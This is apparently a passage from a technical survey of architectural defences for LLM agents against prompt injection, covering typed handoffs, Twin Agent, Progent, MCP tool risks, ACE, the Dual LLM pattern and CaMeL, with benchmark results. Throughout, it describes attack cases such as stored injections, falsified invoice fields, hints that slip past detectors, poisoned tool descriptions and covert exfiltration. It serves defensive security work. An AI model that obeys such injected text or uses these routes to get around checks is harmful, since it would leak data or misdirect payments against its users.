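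The program does let through one piece of outside text, the meeting's description, which it copies into the calendar as an opaque variable. The privileged agent cannot read the description then, but it has access to the calendar, so it may read the description when it arranges the next meeting. This would be a stored injection, and a real product would have to keep event descriptions away from the privileged agent.

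The bug-fixing agent works from bug reports that anyone can file on a public software project. In the test, the attacker's text told it to create an unrelated file. Jacob and colleagues used 180 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark for programming agents. The defended version has four stages:

1. The quarantined model investigates the report and returns one of about 50 bug types, one of three sizes for the fix, and a list of places in the code. Each place consists of a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "suspected source of the bug".
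2. A planner model, which never sees the report, writes three repair plans based on this handoff.
3. A judge model that has read the report chooses the best plan but can return only its number.
4. The privileged agent repairs a clean copy of the code, using the handoff and the chosen plan.

Only the bug-fixing agent lost utility, making about a third fewer successful repairs. The shopping agent mainly needs buyers' overall opinion of a product, and the calendar agent needs a time. Both fit into the schema with little information lost. A bug report, however, often explains what the program should have done instead, which no file number or bug type can express. The privileged agent is told where to look but has to infer what the users wanted. Jacob and colleagues also attribute the loss to the role of natural language in these reports, even though they had tested their schema at length on a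 separate set of bugs.

The gains in the other two cases are too small to be meaningful, since one percentage point for the calendar agent is a single meeting. Each zero attack rate comes from one fixed message, so the design is stronger evidence than the rates. A more sophisticated message might fool the quarantined model more thoroughly, but the handoff would still have no field that could pass it on.

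A number can still point the privileged agent to an instruction, however. If an outsider had once contributed code containing a malicious comment, a false bug report could make the quarantined model return that file and line, and the privileged agent would read the comment. A valid supplier number could do the same if the supplier's record contained text that the supplier can edit. The design is safe only if outsiders could not have written any text that the handoff can lead the privileged agent to read.

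### How much an invoice can communicate

For the accounts-payable agent, the schema could have five fields. The last column gives the number of bits each field can carry, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice:

| Field | Permitted values | Number of values | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A number from the company's list | 500 | 8.97 |
| Amount | 0 to 10,000,000 cents | 10,000,001 | 23.25 |
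| Due date | One of the next 90 days | 90 | 6.49 |
| Category | A type of expense from a fixed list | 12 | 3.58 |
| Possible duplicate | Yes or no | 2 | 1.00 |
| Whole record | Any combination | About 10.8 trillion | 43.3 |

The calculation uses a standard result from information theory, which *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies to agents. If a channel has no random noise and *N* possible outputs, its capacity is

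*C* = log₂ *N*

bits. The numbers of values multiply, so the bits add up. At eight bits per character, 43 bits is room for less than six characters of text. Further processing cannot increase the amount of information, so the limit holds for every later step, as long as the agent does not go back to the invoice or to other text from the same sender.

The limit applies to each invoice separately, so someone who sends 100 invoices can fill 100 records, which together can hold about 540 characters. The company can keep this text from accumulating by starting the privileged model with an empty context for every invoice.

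*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks types by the same measure, with Booleans lowest, then fixed lists, then free text, which has no upper limit. A company's rules could then let a Boolean taken from untrusted text inform a consequential action, because the text's influence is limited to one bit. But the number of bits measures how much an attacker can communicate, not how much harm each choice can do. If the invoice schema had a field for whether to approve the payment, an attacker could steal the full amount by controlling that one bit.

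An attacker who controls the quarantined model can still select any of the 10.8 trillion records. Instructions hidden in an invoice for $1,000 could make the model report $100,000, attribute the invoice to a different supplier or answer "no" in the duplicate field. The schema permits all of these false values. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop this kind of deception.

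Some of these lies don't need prompt injection, since the sender could print the wrong amount on the invoice. Injection also gives the sender influence over fields they should not control. The company can take those fields away from the model. If suppliers submit invoices through a portal, the login identifies the supplier. Ordinary code can look for duplicates by comparing the invoice number with earlier ones, without showing that number to the privileged model. This leaves the amount, due date and category, which together hold about 33 bits. The program can check the amount against an open order before it pays.

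Providers also limit the size of a schema. OpenAI allows up to 1,000 enum values per schema, and a single list with more than 250 values may contain at most 15,000 characters in total. For 500 suppliers, that is an average of 30 characters each, which is more than enough for supplier numbers. A company with several thousand suppliers could make the field an integer and have its own code check that the number exists.

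### Why valid JSON is not enough

Developers usually exchange structured data in JSON, a text format with labelled fields. A field can be a number or a Boolean, but it can also be a string, which holds any text. Anthropic's sample schema for invoices uses strings for the invoice number, the date, the customer's name and each item's description. A reply with a paragraph of malicious instructions in an item's description would satisfy that schema. The sample is meant to show how to extract data, and it would be unsafe for passing data to a model that can make payments.

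Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, measured how much such a format helps. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents with many tools. The agent's task was to summarise emails, and the attackers wanted it to send an email of their own. The attacks came from an earlier public contest run by Microsoft. Of 22,899 distinct attacks that had worked in the contest, 649 also worked on a single OpenClaw agent running GPT-5 mini. Cheng and Tsao ran these 649 again with two changes, separately and together:

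| Version | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no defence | 649 | 100% |
| One agent that writes its summary in JSON | 92 | 14.18% |
| Separate reader and actor, ordinary text between them | 2 | 0.31% |
| Separate reader and actor, JSON between them | 0 | 0% |

JSON alone gave the least protection because the agent that read the malicious email could still send email itself. When the attacker's goal was to steal budget figures, 28.3% of attacks still succeeded. With two agents, the agent that read the email could only save a summary, so an attack also had to carry over into the summary and get the second agent, which had the email tool, to act on it.

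Cheng and Tsao conclude that their defence holds however convincing an attack is, but their data do not support this. The JSON had free-text fields for the email summary and action items, and 63.7% of the summaries in the full version contained material from the injection. The actor therefore often received the attacker's content and did not act on it, a result that depends on GPT-5 mini and these particular messages. People had written the messages to fool one agent, and Cheng and Tsao did not test any designed to pass through a summary. The 100% baseline also exaggerates the improvements, because it includes only attacks that had already worked once, and some of those might have failed on a second try even without a defence.

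The reader has no email tool, so no message can make it send email. The actor has no equally firm protection until the handoff contains only numbers and values from fixed lists instead of strings. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends passing on only specific fields, "e.g., enums or validated JSON". Validated JSON helps only if the validation also excludes free text. According to the guide, structured outputs and isolation greatly reduce the risk but don't remove it entirely.

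### One reader for each document

If one quarantined model read a whole week's invoices together, a single malicious invoice could make it falsify the records of every other supplier. The map-reduce pattern avoids this by having a separate model read each document and return a restricted result in the "map" step. The "reduce" step then combines the results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe two ways to do the combining. Ordinary code can do it, for instance by counting or ranking, or a model with tools can do it after a check confirms that the results contain no instructions.

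One published example is an agent that searches a company's files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and returns a Boolean indicating whether it contains an invoice. A malicious file can get itself classed as an invoice, but its author could have achieved the same by submitting a real one. The file cannot make the agent open other files or send files to someone else. This protection disappears if the model that writes the email reads the selected files. File names are also a risk because outsiders often choose them, so that model should refer to files by number.

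The pattern also suits hiring. An applicant can hide text in a résumé to inflate their own score, but they cannot make the agent reject everyone who worked for a certain company, because the model that reads the hidden text never handles another résumé.

The reduce step can weaken an attack further by taking the median of the scores instead of the average. If nine reviews give a product a score of 9 and a fake one gives it 0, the average falls to 8.1 but the median stays at 9. An attacker would have to write about half of the reviews to control the median.

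Using a separate reader for each document also protects confidentiality, since a model given only one supplier's invoice cannot leak another supplier's prices. However, no model can then compare two documents. If two invoices describe the same delivery in different words, the agent will detect this only if the schema includes a field that links them, such as an order number.

### Twin Agent

Some of the same researchers responded to the loss of utility in bug fixing by allowing a little free text through. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, July 2026) describes two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads everything, including the bug report, but the commands it writes never run. The Safe Agent can run commands and change the code but cannot read the report. Before each of the Safe Agent's steps, the Explore Agent may send it a hint of up to 100 characters.

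Such short hints can be enough because the Explore Agent sees everything the Safe Agent has done. It only has to supply the information the Safe Agent still needs for its next action, not summarise the whole report. The idea comes from a compression technique, also used for video, that transmits only the difference between the actual data and what the receiver could predict. As further safeguards, a detector screens each hint for injected instructions, and the Safe Agent's instructions warn that hints are untrusted.

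Twin Agent, using GPT-5.2, fixed 62.5% of 232 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, compared with 61.2% for an undefended agent. A fixed set of attacks succeeded 97.0% of the time against the undefended agent and never against Twin Agent. Two separated models that could not communicate fixed none of the bugs. Hu and colleagues did not test a typed handoff on the same bugs, but it had lowered the fix rate by 23 percentage points with the same model on a similar selection of bugs.

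Results on other office-like tasks were more mixed. On AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and hints of up to 200 characters, the attack success rate fell from 41.5% to 0.1% and overall utility hardly changed, but utility in the Slack suite fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. On 60 customer-management and finance tasks from the DecodingTrust-Agent benchmark, two attacks still succeeded with each of the two models tested.

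At eight bits per character, a 100-character hint can carry 800 bits, about 18 times as much as the invoice record, and the Explore Agent can send another hint at every step. One hint is long enough to hold an instruction to delete a file. Hu and colleagues therefore tested the bug-fixing version with an adaptive attack. An attacking model first refined a short malicious hint over up to 100 rounds. The researchers then added text to the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy that hint word for word, and it did so every time.

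In complete runs, 11 of the 232 attacks succeeded (4.7%). Malicious hints got past the detector in 57 runs, but the Safe Agent usually checked them against the code and found the real bug. When the researchers repeated the 11 successful attacks five times each, none of the 55 attempts worked. Chance evidently played a large part in the original successes, but an attacker can get more chances by filing more bug reports.

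Hu and colleagues also varied the maximum length of the hints. Longer hints helped the Safe Agent fix more bugs but made attacks more likely to succeed. A developer can choose the limit, but one long enough for a useful hint will usually be long enough for a harmful one. At limits of 50 and 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much per bug as the undefended agent.

Twin Agent gives up the guarantee that no text written by an attacker can reach the model with the tools. It relies instead on the assumption that no short message can both get past the detector and manipulate the Safe Agent. Hu and colleagues base this on their observation that attacks on the strongest current models tend to be long, and they say the design "provides no formal guarantees". The risk may be acceptable for a bug-fixing agent if a programmer reviews every change before release. There is little reason to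 accept this risk for a payment agent, because amounts, dates and supplier numbers already fit into typed fields.

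## How should tools be designed so that a misled agent can do little harm?

A typed handoff limits what an attacker can tell the privileged model, but false values still get through, and some agents have to read outside text directly. The harm a misled agent can do then depends on its tools. A general tool accepts almost any request of its kind, such as any SQL query, email or payment. A narrow tool does one job and lets the model choose only the details that job leaves open.

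The accounts-payable agent has had a general payment tool so far, which takes an amount, an account and a date from the model. A narrow replacement, `pay_approved_invoice`, would take only an invoice number and a date. The application would supply everything else:

| Part of the payment | Who supplies it | Limit or source |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | The model | Must belong to an approved, unpaid invoice |
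| Payment date | The model | Between today and the due date |
| Amount | The application | The invoice record, after the check against the order |
| Bank account | The application | The supplier table |
| Reference line | The application | A fixed text with the invoice number |
| Clerk's identity and spending limit | The application | The clerk's login |

A misled model can still pay an approved invoice too early or leave one unpaid, but it cannot choose the payee's account or leak another supplier's prices in the reference line. This protection depends on the agent having no tool for approving invoices. If it had one, an injected instruction could make it approve the attacker's invoice and then pay it.

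A general tool can remain dangerous even when developers permit only some of its commands. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that organises a user's files through the shell, the text interface to an operating system. If the assistant may use `find`, an attacker may be able to run any code unless the program checks the arguments carefully, because `find` has an option that starts another program for each file it finds. A misled assistant could also do harm by combining just two harmless-looking commands, using `find` to locate sensitive files and `mv` to move them to a public network drive.

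Asking users to confirm each shell command helps less than it seems to, because many users cannot read shell commands and an attacker can make a harmful one look ordinary. A clerk can much more easily judge a request to pay invoice 4417.

### Action-selector

Developers can also control how the result of one tool call affects the next. The strictest option is to show the model no results. In the action-selector pattern, developers write a list of permitted actions, some with blanks for values such as an order number. The model reads the user's request, picks an action and fills in any blanks. Ordinary code runs the action and sends the result straight to the user. A clerk who asks what the company owes this week would see a list of invoices that the model never reads, so nothing in those invoices can mislead the model.

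The request itself may still contain an injection, for instance in a supplier's email the clerk pasted in. The model may then pick the wrong action, so every action on the list has to be safe to run by mistake. For the furniture retailer's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare the fixed list with a simpler safeguard, a classifier that decides whether a question is about furniture. An attacker can get past the classifier by adding a furniture question to an unrelated request. With the fixed list, the attacker can at most trigger an action the company already allows.

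The weakness is that the agent cannot react to what it finds. For example, it could not read an invoice and then decide whether to pay it. It also fails on requests that the developers did not foresee, and developers spend most of their effort designing the actions.

### Plan-then-execute

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model may see results, but it has to choose its tools beforehand:

1. The model reads the user's request, but no outside data, and writes a list of tool calls.
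2. The program fixes the list.
3. The program runs the calls in order, and the model can use earlier results to fill in later arguments.
4. The program refuses any call that is not on the list.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. The plan has two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that sends an email to John's address. Instructions hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, whose address is already in the plan, but they can rewrite the body of the email.

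Corrupted arguments can do serious damage. If the user is replying to an attacker's email, hidden text in that email could make the assistant search for more confidential information than the reply needs, then encode it in the reply using invisible characters.

The accounts-payable agent has the same problem if it keeps its general payment tool. Its plan to open the invoice, look up the supplier and schedule a payment would still run as written if text in the invoice changed the account number. The narrow tool prevents this because the application supplies the account. If the clerk names the invoice, the plan can also fix the invoice number before the agent opens anything.

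### Context-minimisation

A fixed plan offers no protection against instructions in the user's own request, since the model writes the plan from that request. The context-minimisation pattern stops some of these attacks by deleting the request once the model has acted on it. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds instructions to offer a large discount. The model first turns the message into a database query for the latest offers. The program then removes the message, including the demand for a discount, from the context, and the model writes the reply from only the query and its results.

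However, the model wrote the query with the message still in its context, so the message could have distorted it. Any free text that the model copied into the query also survives the deletion. The pattern doesn't stop injections in the results, which arrive after the program has removed the message. The reply may also be worse, because the model no longer has access to legitimate requests that the query left out, such as a preference for a short answer.

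### Should the plan stay fixed?

Fixed plans can fail without any attacker. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper written mostly at NVIDIA, argues that agents in changing environments often need to replan. In one of its examples, a user asks for a chart of last week's sales, but the plan uses an outdated address for the billing service, so the call returns an error. A useful agent would look up the new address, but an agent bound to its plan may repeat the failing call and never finish.

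Debugging depends even more on replanning. Each failed test determines which part of the code the agent should examine next, and each repair may change what fails next. Developers could add branches to the plan, such as "if the call fails, read the documentation", but Xiang and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the relevant errors in advance, and that an attacker who can cause an error can also choose which branch the agent follows.

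They make a similar argument about fixed permissions, using the rule that CaMeL, a defence that runs fixed plans, applies to AgentDojo's payment tool. Roughly, the rule allows a payment only if the user supplied the recipient and the recipient may see all the details of the payment. This blocks a legitimate request to pay a bill that arrived by email, because the recipient's details are in the bill. It also allows a malicious page to inflate a payment if a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online. The accounts-payable agent avoids both errors by taking the account from the supplier table and limiting the amount to that of an open order. But its developers can write those rules in advance only because they know how the company pays invoices.

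Replanning is a security risk because instructions hidden in tool results can change the agent's plan. Xiang and colleagues call this a "security paradox". They propose that a model judge each change, seeing only a structured record of the current plan and the proposed change, without the outside text that prompted it. This would give an attacker much less room to persuade the judge. But a proposed change can itself be the attack, for example if it adds a malicious software package with a plausible name. Xiang and colleagues concede that such a system cannot be perfectly secure. They want it to stop easy attacks and make the rest harder to carry out.

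Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models, so they recommend building agents that can do less. They think an email and calendar assistant, for example, is very unlikely to need outside text to determine which actions it takes or in what order.

Existing test results do little to settle this disagreement, since Xiang and colleagues find that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning or a change of permissions. They also limit their argument to general-purpose agents and exclude those with predefined workflows, which narrows the disagreement. If a billing service moves, a payment agent can stop and wait for a developer to update the tool. A debugging agent that stopped at every unexpected error would be nearly useless, so it has to replan and rely on other limits, such as a sandbox.

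### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that lets an agent's permissions change during a task but checks every change. Its policies consist of rules about tool names and arguments, and ordinary code compares each tool call with them before the call runs. In the paper's notation, two rules for the general payment tool could look like this:

```
forbid schedule_payment when { 5000 < amount },
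  fallback request user inspection
allow schedule_payment when { account in ["A17", "A52"] },
  fallback return "Use an account from the supplier table"
```

Progent applies "forbid" rules first, then "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. A $6,000 payment therefore goes to the clerk for a decision, and a $400 payment to an unlisted account fails. Progent can also respond to a blocked call by ending the run or by returning an error message so that the agent can try another way.

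These rules apply to each call separately, so a misled agent could still make ten payments of $4,900 or pay one listed supplier for another's invoice. The narrow payment tool prevents both by tying each payment to a single invoice record.

Writing rules by hand for every possible request would be impractical, so a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy may need an update, without seeing the call's result. If it does, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. Progent applies the new policy *P*′ automatically only if

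*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that *P*′ allows nothing that *P* blocked. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all hold at once, checks this by looking for a call that *P*′ would allow and *P* would not. If there is one, the update is an expansion and needs approval from a person or from a preset rule.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the agent needs tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Expanding the policy to allow these tools requires approval. When the agent learns the right Slack username, Progent narrows the posting rule to that user without asking. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if that instruction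 misleads the model that writes the policy, permission to send email would be another expansion, which the user can refuse.

Shi and colleagues tested several ways of handling updates on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer:

| Version | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| All updates accepted automatically | 1.0% |
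| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The widely quoted drop from 39.9% to 1.0% comes from the version that accepted every expansion, which Shi and colleagues chose to imitate a careless user. The agent's utility stayed about the same as without the defense. But the solver's check had no effect in this version, so the result shows how well GPT-4o writes policies against a fixed set of attacks. Only 6% of updates were expansions, which suggests that reviewing them would be manageable.

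Xiang and colleagues object that Progent gives raw tool results to the model that updates the policy, so an attacker can target that model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) likewise warns that malicious tool results may loosen the rules. The solver prevents this only if someone refuses the bad expansions. An attacker could also exploit narrowing. If a policy already allows Slack messages to anyone, an attacker who controls the next tool result could get the rule narrowed to the attacker's own account. Narisetty and colleagues tried a hand-written adaptive attack on a small model and found no increase in successful attacks.

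Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a product page that leads a shopping agent to prefer one product. It also does not control what the agent tells the user. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

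### Tools from third parties: the Model Context Protocol

An agent's model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, which another company may have written. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for agents to find and call tools on outside servers. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A server lists its tools, giving each a name, a plain-language description, an input schema and sometimes an output schema. The agent's program passes the list to the model and sends the model's calls to the server in a standard format.

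*Tools*, part of the Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026, requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit how often agents call a tool and sanitise outputs. If a tool has an output schema, the tool's results must conform to it. On the agent's side, the specification only recommends checking results against the schema and letting a person refuse calls.

A server can follow all these rules and still offer a dangerous tool. One of the specification's examples, `execute_sql`, accepts any query as a string. Output schemas are optional and may allow free text. The specification also recommends showing a tool's error messages to the model so it can correct its mistakes, which gives a malicious server another way to send text to the model.

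Model Context Protocol servers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the protocol does not enforce these labels. Its maintainers point out on the protocol's blog (2026) that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Agent programs must therefore treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Even accurate labels would not show how risky a tool is in combination with others. A tool that searches email becomes much more dangerous when the agent can also send messages outside the company, and users often combine tools from several servers in one session.

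The July revision also removed sessions, which servers used to keep track of work in progress, from the protocol, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server that needs to keep track of a shopping basket, for example, now gives the model an identifier, which the model passes back with each later call. A misled model could pass back the identifier of someone else's basket. The specification calls such an identifier "a name, not a capability" and advises servers that can identify the caller to check the caller's rights on every call. The invoice number in `pay_approved_invoice` needs the same check.

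Tool descriptions can carry an injection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes malicious MCP servers that hide instructions in them to make an agent leak data. The agent may read these instructions before it opens any documents. Servers may also change their tools, so a company that reviews descriptions should store the approved text and block any tool whose description changes.

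### ACE

In *ACE* (2026), Li, Mallick and colleagues attacked IsolateGPT through an app's description. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence, runs each third-party app separately but lets its planning model read all the apps' descriptions. In the demonstration, a user asked for the fare between two streets, which two installed apps, MetroHail and QuickRide, could calculate. QuickRide's description contained an instruction to leave out MetroHail. The planner followed it, so the user saw only QuickRide's fare.

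Their own system, ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute), plans before any model reads a description:

1. A model reads only the user's request and, if needed, a trusted summary of the setting. It invents the apps it would like to have, each with typed inputs and outputs, and writes a short program that uses them. To summarise a file, it might invent a document loader and a text summariser.
2. The system looks for installed apps that can do these jobs. A model compares one invented app with one installed app at a time, so an app's description cannot get a competitor excluded.
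3. Ordinary code checks where the program would send data. It rejects a plan that passes bank details to an email app with clearance only for personal data.
4. Each app runs in its own sandbox, with only the data and permissions it needs. The program treats whatever the app returns as a value of the declared type.

In another test, QuickRide returned instructions to report a false fare for MetroHail. IsolateGPT passed the false fare on to the user, while ACE showed MetroHail's real fare and a type error for QuickRide.

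On InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks through app outputs, ACE never ran the attacker's app. This follows almost directly from its design, because an app's output cannot add a call to a finished program. ACE used the right app in 60% to 85% of cases, depending on the models, but the benchmark did not check whether the answers were correct. In a LangChain test that did check the final results, ACE completed at least 80% of tasks in each of three groups with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. With GPT-4o and o3-mini combined, it completed only 66.7% of the database tasks.

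ACE ran an attacker's app in 3 of 2,000 trials on Agent Security Bench. Li and colleagues do not count these as security failures, because the apps' descriptions matched the requests and the injected text played no part. But a company would still have sent its request to an attacker's app, which could return false figures of the right type. ACE can stop an app from taking over the plan, but someone still has to decide which apps to install.

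ACE also has the usual limits of a fixed plan. Its programs can contain branches and loops, so a malicious app may be able to influence which branch runs, though it can't add new ones. Li and colleagues also offer no formal guarantee that its data-flow check catches every leak, because the planning language is a subset of Python, whose behaviour is too complex for them to analyse completely.

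## How can an agent use a value it may not read?

Some data an agent handles does not fit a typed field and is not stored in a trusted database. For example, a clerk may want a summary of a supplier's email, or want a file sent to an address that appears only in someone's meeting notes. The privileged model must not read such text, but it can pass the text on as an opaque variable.

### The Dual LLM pattern

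Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed pairing a privileged model with a quarantined one and placing a third component between them. This controller, which is ordinary code, runs the tools, stores the results and keeps them out of the privileged model's context. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the three work together like this:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
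2. The privileged model asks for the latest email under the name `$VAR1`. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
5. The privileged model writes a reply that contains the name `$VAR2`. The controller replaces the name with the summary as it displays the reply.

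If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's inbox, the quarantined model may obey it, but it can only produce a bad summary. Willison allows one exception to the ban on reading its output. The controller may pass on a category after checking that it is on a fixed list, as with a typed handoff.

The bad summary can still do harm when it reaches the user. It might include instructions to paste scrambled text containing private data into an attacker's website. Links and images in the reply also need strict limits because they can leak data, as in EchoLeak.

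Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

### Sending Bob a document

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) accepts that researchers at Google DeepMind found another flaw. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. The privileged model can plan the whole task without reading the notes: find them, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it.

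An attacker who can write in the notes cannot add a step to this plan, but can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The controller will then put that address into the email, and the attacker will receive the document even though every step ran as planned. Checking the format doesn't help, because the attacker's address is as well formed as Bob's. The attacker could also change the document's name so that the assistant fetches a more valuable file.

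Untrusted data can determine what goes into a tool call even when it does not determine which tool runs. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) calls this an unsafe data flow. In the formal model of the pattern in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), an injection can likewise corrupt an answer but cannot add a call. The corrupted answer may depend on everything in the quarantined model's prompt, including any confidential text, so each quarantined call should receive only what it needs.

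### CaMeL's program and its records

The DeepMind researchers' own design, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), keeps the two models and adds a record of where every value came from. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues class it as a code-then-execute design, in which a model writes a complete program before any tool runs. The privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside data. For Bob's document, it might write this program:

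```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes, str)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, Email)
document = get_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Your document",
           attachment=document)
```

CaMeL uses a restricted form of Python, which current models write well. It leaves out features that make a program hard to analyse, such as arbitrary `while` loops. A custom interpreter evaluates the program one part at a time and records which earlier values each new value depends on. Standard Python would compute the same values without recording these dependencies. Together, the dependencies form a graph of the data's path through the program.

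Each value also carries tags, which CaMeL's designers call capabilities. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the two kinds: "Sources" records where the value came from, and "Readers" records who may see it. The tags can differ between parts of one result. In a calendar entry, for example, the description is trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if someone else did, while the user and the people invited may read the entry. For Bob's document, the records could look like this:

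| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A shared file that outsiders can edit | People with access to the notes |
| `name` | The notes, through the quarantined model | People with access to the notes |
| `address` | The notes, through the quarantined model | People with access to the notes |
| `document` | The company's file store, using `name` | People with access to the document |
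| Subject line | The privileged model's program | Anyone |

The address stays marked as untrusted even if the quarantined model extracts it correctly. In a similar example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an email contains an injection and the reply still goes to the right person, but the recipient remains marked as untrusted. This is because the tag records the address's origin, and the interpreter cannot determine whether the address is right. The injection cannot alter the reply's subject or body, which are fixed text in the program.

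The separation can also protect privacy, because the company that hosts the privileged model never receives the contents of emails or files. Willison points out that extracting an address is easier than planning, so a smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own computer.

### The blocked call

Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which in CaMeL is a short Python function. The function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns a decision with a reason. A simple policy for email could be:

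```
def check_send_email(recipient, attachment):
    if is_trusted(recipient):
        return Allowed()
    if can_read(recipient, attachment):
        return Allowed()
    return Denied("Untrusted address, no access to file")
```

If the notes contain the attacker's address, the first test fails because the address came from the notes, and the second fails because the attacker is not allowed to read the document. The interpreter then stops the program before it sends the email. If the address is Bob's and Bob already has access to the document, the second test passes and the program sends the email.

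If Bob does not have access, the policy blocks the legitimate request too, because the tags mark his address and the attacker's as equally untrusted. Only the user can tell which address is right. The assistant can ask the user to approve the address, which is a form of endorsement. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users may tire of approval requests and that someone has to write and maintain the policies. Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence of its kind but is uneasy about any design that requires users to think about security policies.

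The sample policy could also let Bob receive a confidential document. If the user types Bob's address into the request, the address counts as trusted and the policy allows the email, whichever file the altered notes name. Requiring both a trusted address and existing access to the file would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from sending Bob a file he cannot already open, which is a common reason for sending one.

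The accounts-payable agent's program could extract a supplier number from an invoice and use it to look up a bank account in the supplier table. The account depends on the invoice as well as the table, because the invoice determined which row the tool returned. A policy that rejected every value derived from untrusted data would block this ordinary payment. The developers need a policy that accepts accounts from that table, along with a check against an open order in case the supplier number is false.

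CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they are poorly suited to rules about a whole task, such as a rule that the agent must eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the complete program before it runs. Their software maps the program's possible paths, and a model checker searches all of them for one that breaks a rule, such as a path on which the agent disconnects a computer from the network without a person's approval. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of that path and can write a better program before any tool runs. This method could express 22 of the 28 AgentDojo policies they took from CaMeL. The other six depend on facts known only at run time, such as who can open a shared file at that moment.

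### Results on AgentDojo

CaMeL is usually reported to complete 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives 67%, the result in the first version of the CaMeL paper. The rate depends heavily on the model and the set-up. In an adapted re-run in *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks.

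CaMeL increases token use more sharply than it lowers the completion rate. On the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). These counts exclude tool descriptions because the provider does not disclose how its interface converts them into tokens.

Some failures come from the policies. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran the benchmark without any attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, both CaMeL and their own checker blocked 17 of the 97 tasks. In another 22 tasks, neither blocked the program, but it failed to do what the user wanted.

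AgentDojo is also a favourable test for a planner that cannot see its data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two of CaMeL's designers, reports that the programs CaMeL wrote for AgentDojo averaged 52 lines, 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. About 79% of the branches depended on values the planner could anticipate when it wrote the program. Office work in which each document raises a new question would probably need many more branches.

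AgentDojo can count an attack as successful even when no tool call goes wrong. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem from tests of a system other than CaMeL. The benchmark searches the agent's answer for certain words, so an agent that quotes a hotel review containing the attacker's text counts as compromised. CaMeL can fail in the same way, because controlling tool calls does not make the text shown to the user true. A clearly marked quotation does little harm, but a summary that presents the attacker's praise as the agent's own advice could mislead the user.

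Tallam and Miller give a more serious example, a PDF containing an instruction to forward the file to an outside address. If the agent's summary repeats the instruction, an employee may follow it even though the agent could not. Tallam and Miller propose scanning answers for such text, but the scan, like other detectors, can miss some of it.

### What the program can branch on

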